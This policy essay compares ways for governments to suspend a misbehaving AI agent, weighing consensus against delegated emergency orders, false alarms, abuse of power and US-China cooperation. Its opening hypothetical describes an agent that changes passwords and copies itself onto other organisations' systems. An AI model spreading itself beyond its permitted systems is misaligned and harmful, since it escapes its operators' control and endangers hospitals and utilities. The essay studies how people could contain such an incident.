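Suppose an American company sells an AI agent that maintains computer networks for 50,000 organisations in 30 countries. After an update one Friday night, the agent starts changing passwords and copying itself to other customers' systems. Nobody knows whether the cause is the update, criminals or a foreign state. The company can suspend the agent everywhere but hesitates because hospitals and power companies rely on it.

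The 30 governments belong to a body that deals with such incidents. Under ordinary consensus, the body can ask for a suspension only if no government objects. Under advance delegation, its duty officer can order a 72-hour suspension, and American law makes the order binding unless the US government cancels it. Each entry in the table begins by naming who decides.

| Hour | Ordinary consensus | Advance delegation with later review |
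|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospitals: disconnect affected machines. Company: keeps the agent running while it investigates | The same decisions |
| 2 | Company: tells its customers but no government | Company: notifies the duty officer, as it must when it cannot confirm control |
| 3 | National cyber authorities: each issue their own advice | Duty officer: consults two experts on call and orders a suspension |
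| 4 | Company: waits for proof of the cause | US government: lets the order stand. Company: suspends the agent |
| 8 | Chair: circulates a request for suspension with a 12-hour silence deadline | Duty officer: sends written reasons to all 30 governments |
| 18 | One government: objects to a hint that a foreign state is to blame | Hospitals: restore their systems from backups |
| 24 | Chair: removes the hint and sets a six-hour deadline | Governments: review the order and could end it by majority |
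| 30 | All 30 governments: stay silent, so the request passes | AI institutes: test a repaired version |
| 31 | Company: suspends the agent | Governments: receive the test results |
| 76 | Company: decides when to restart | Governments: vote on renewal, without which the order ends |
| Day 30 | Governments: need consensus to open an inquiry | Independent reviewers: publish their findings. Courts: hear any claim by the company |

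Delegation stops the agent 27 hours sooner than consensus does. If the agent had reached 40 organisations by hour 4 and that number doubled every three hours, it would reach about 20,000 by hour 31. If the number doubled only once a day, the agent would reach fewer than 90 by then, and waiting for consensus would do much less harm. If the agent started with one organisation and the number doubled every ten minutes, it would reach all 50,000 in under three hours, before the duty officer had acted. Only the company or an automatic halt could stop an agent spreading that fast.

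The example favours delegation because the company in it hesitates and the US government cooperates. If the company had suspended the agent in the first hour, the two designs would have differed mainly in how quickly other countries heard about the incident. Without the American law, the duty officer's order would not have been legally binding.

### False alarms

False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose officials examine 1,000 suspicious events a year, of which five are real emergencies. If they recognise 90% of the real ones but mistake 2% of the rest for emergencies, they will raise about 24 alarms, about 20 of them false. After a few false alarms, companies and governments might stop responding.

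Gomez and colleagues nevertheless recommend that officials assume the worst about irreversible harm until they know more. They borrow the argument from environmental economics, which values avoiding an irreversible step because better information may arrive later. But a shutdown can also cause irreversible harm. A patient may die because a hospital's systems are down, and Gruetzemacher warns that his most extreme measure, cutting off power, could cause catastrophic damage. Assuming the worst is therefore a better rule for warnings and brief, narrow suspensions than for shutting down whole networks.

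### Power in few hands

If a duty officer can suspend a product used by thousands of organisations, a government might press the officer to act against a foreign competitor or an unwelcome source of news. The UN's terrorism blacklists are a warning, because people stayed on them for years without learning the evidence against them. An order to suspend an AI product would need written reasons within hours, a way to challenge it in court and an end date that the officer could not extend alone.

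Critics should compare this with the current arrangement, in which a few employees of a private company may make the same decision. In June 2026 OpenAI's on-call staff decided on their own that an evaluation could continue. They had no duty to consult the organisations their agents might affect.

### Whether the United States and China would agree

Wilkinson and colleagues think the United States and China both have strong reasons to refuse binding rules. The United States can regulate its own companies and gains little from letting others do so, while China will not give outsiders access to confidential model weights. This is a serious objection to letting an international official give orders to companies, since the official would have no authority in the two countries where most of the leading developers are.

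That objection is weaker against notification. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) finds that China, the EU and the United States are independently developing similar tools, including graded responses and rapid incident reports. Similar domestic rules do not make rivals willing to share information, and a government might fear revealing how advanced its systems are. But the nuclear treaty did not require access to reactor designs, and the Soviet Union joined it within months of concealing an accident. A limited agreement on AI could require only a warning and a telephone number that someone always answers.

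### Whether companies and national authorities would act first

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, later linked to North Korea, spread around the world and disrupted British hospitals. An independent researcher stopped it on the evening of the first day by buying a domain name, which did not require a vote by any international body. No such body could have voted in time. Britain's new cyber security centre helped coordinate the national response, largely through informal contacts.

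The researcher could act because the program had a flaw that anyone could exploit. An outsider may have no such way to stop an AI system that runs on a company's own servers, and the company might act only where the law compels it to. Blocking a feature country by country, as xAI did with Grok, would not contain an agent that moves between networks, so the company's home government would have to require a worldwide suspension.
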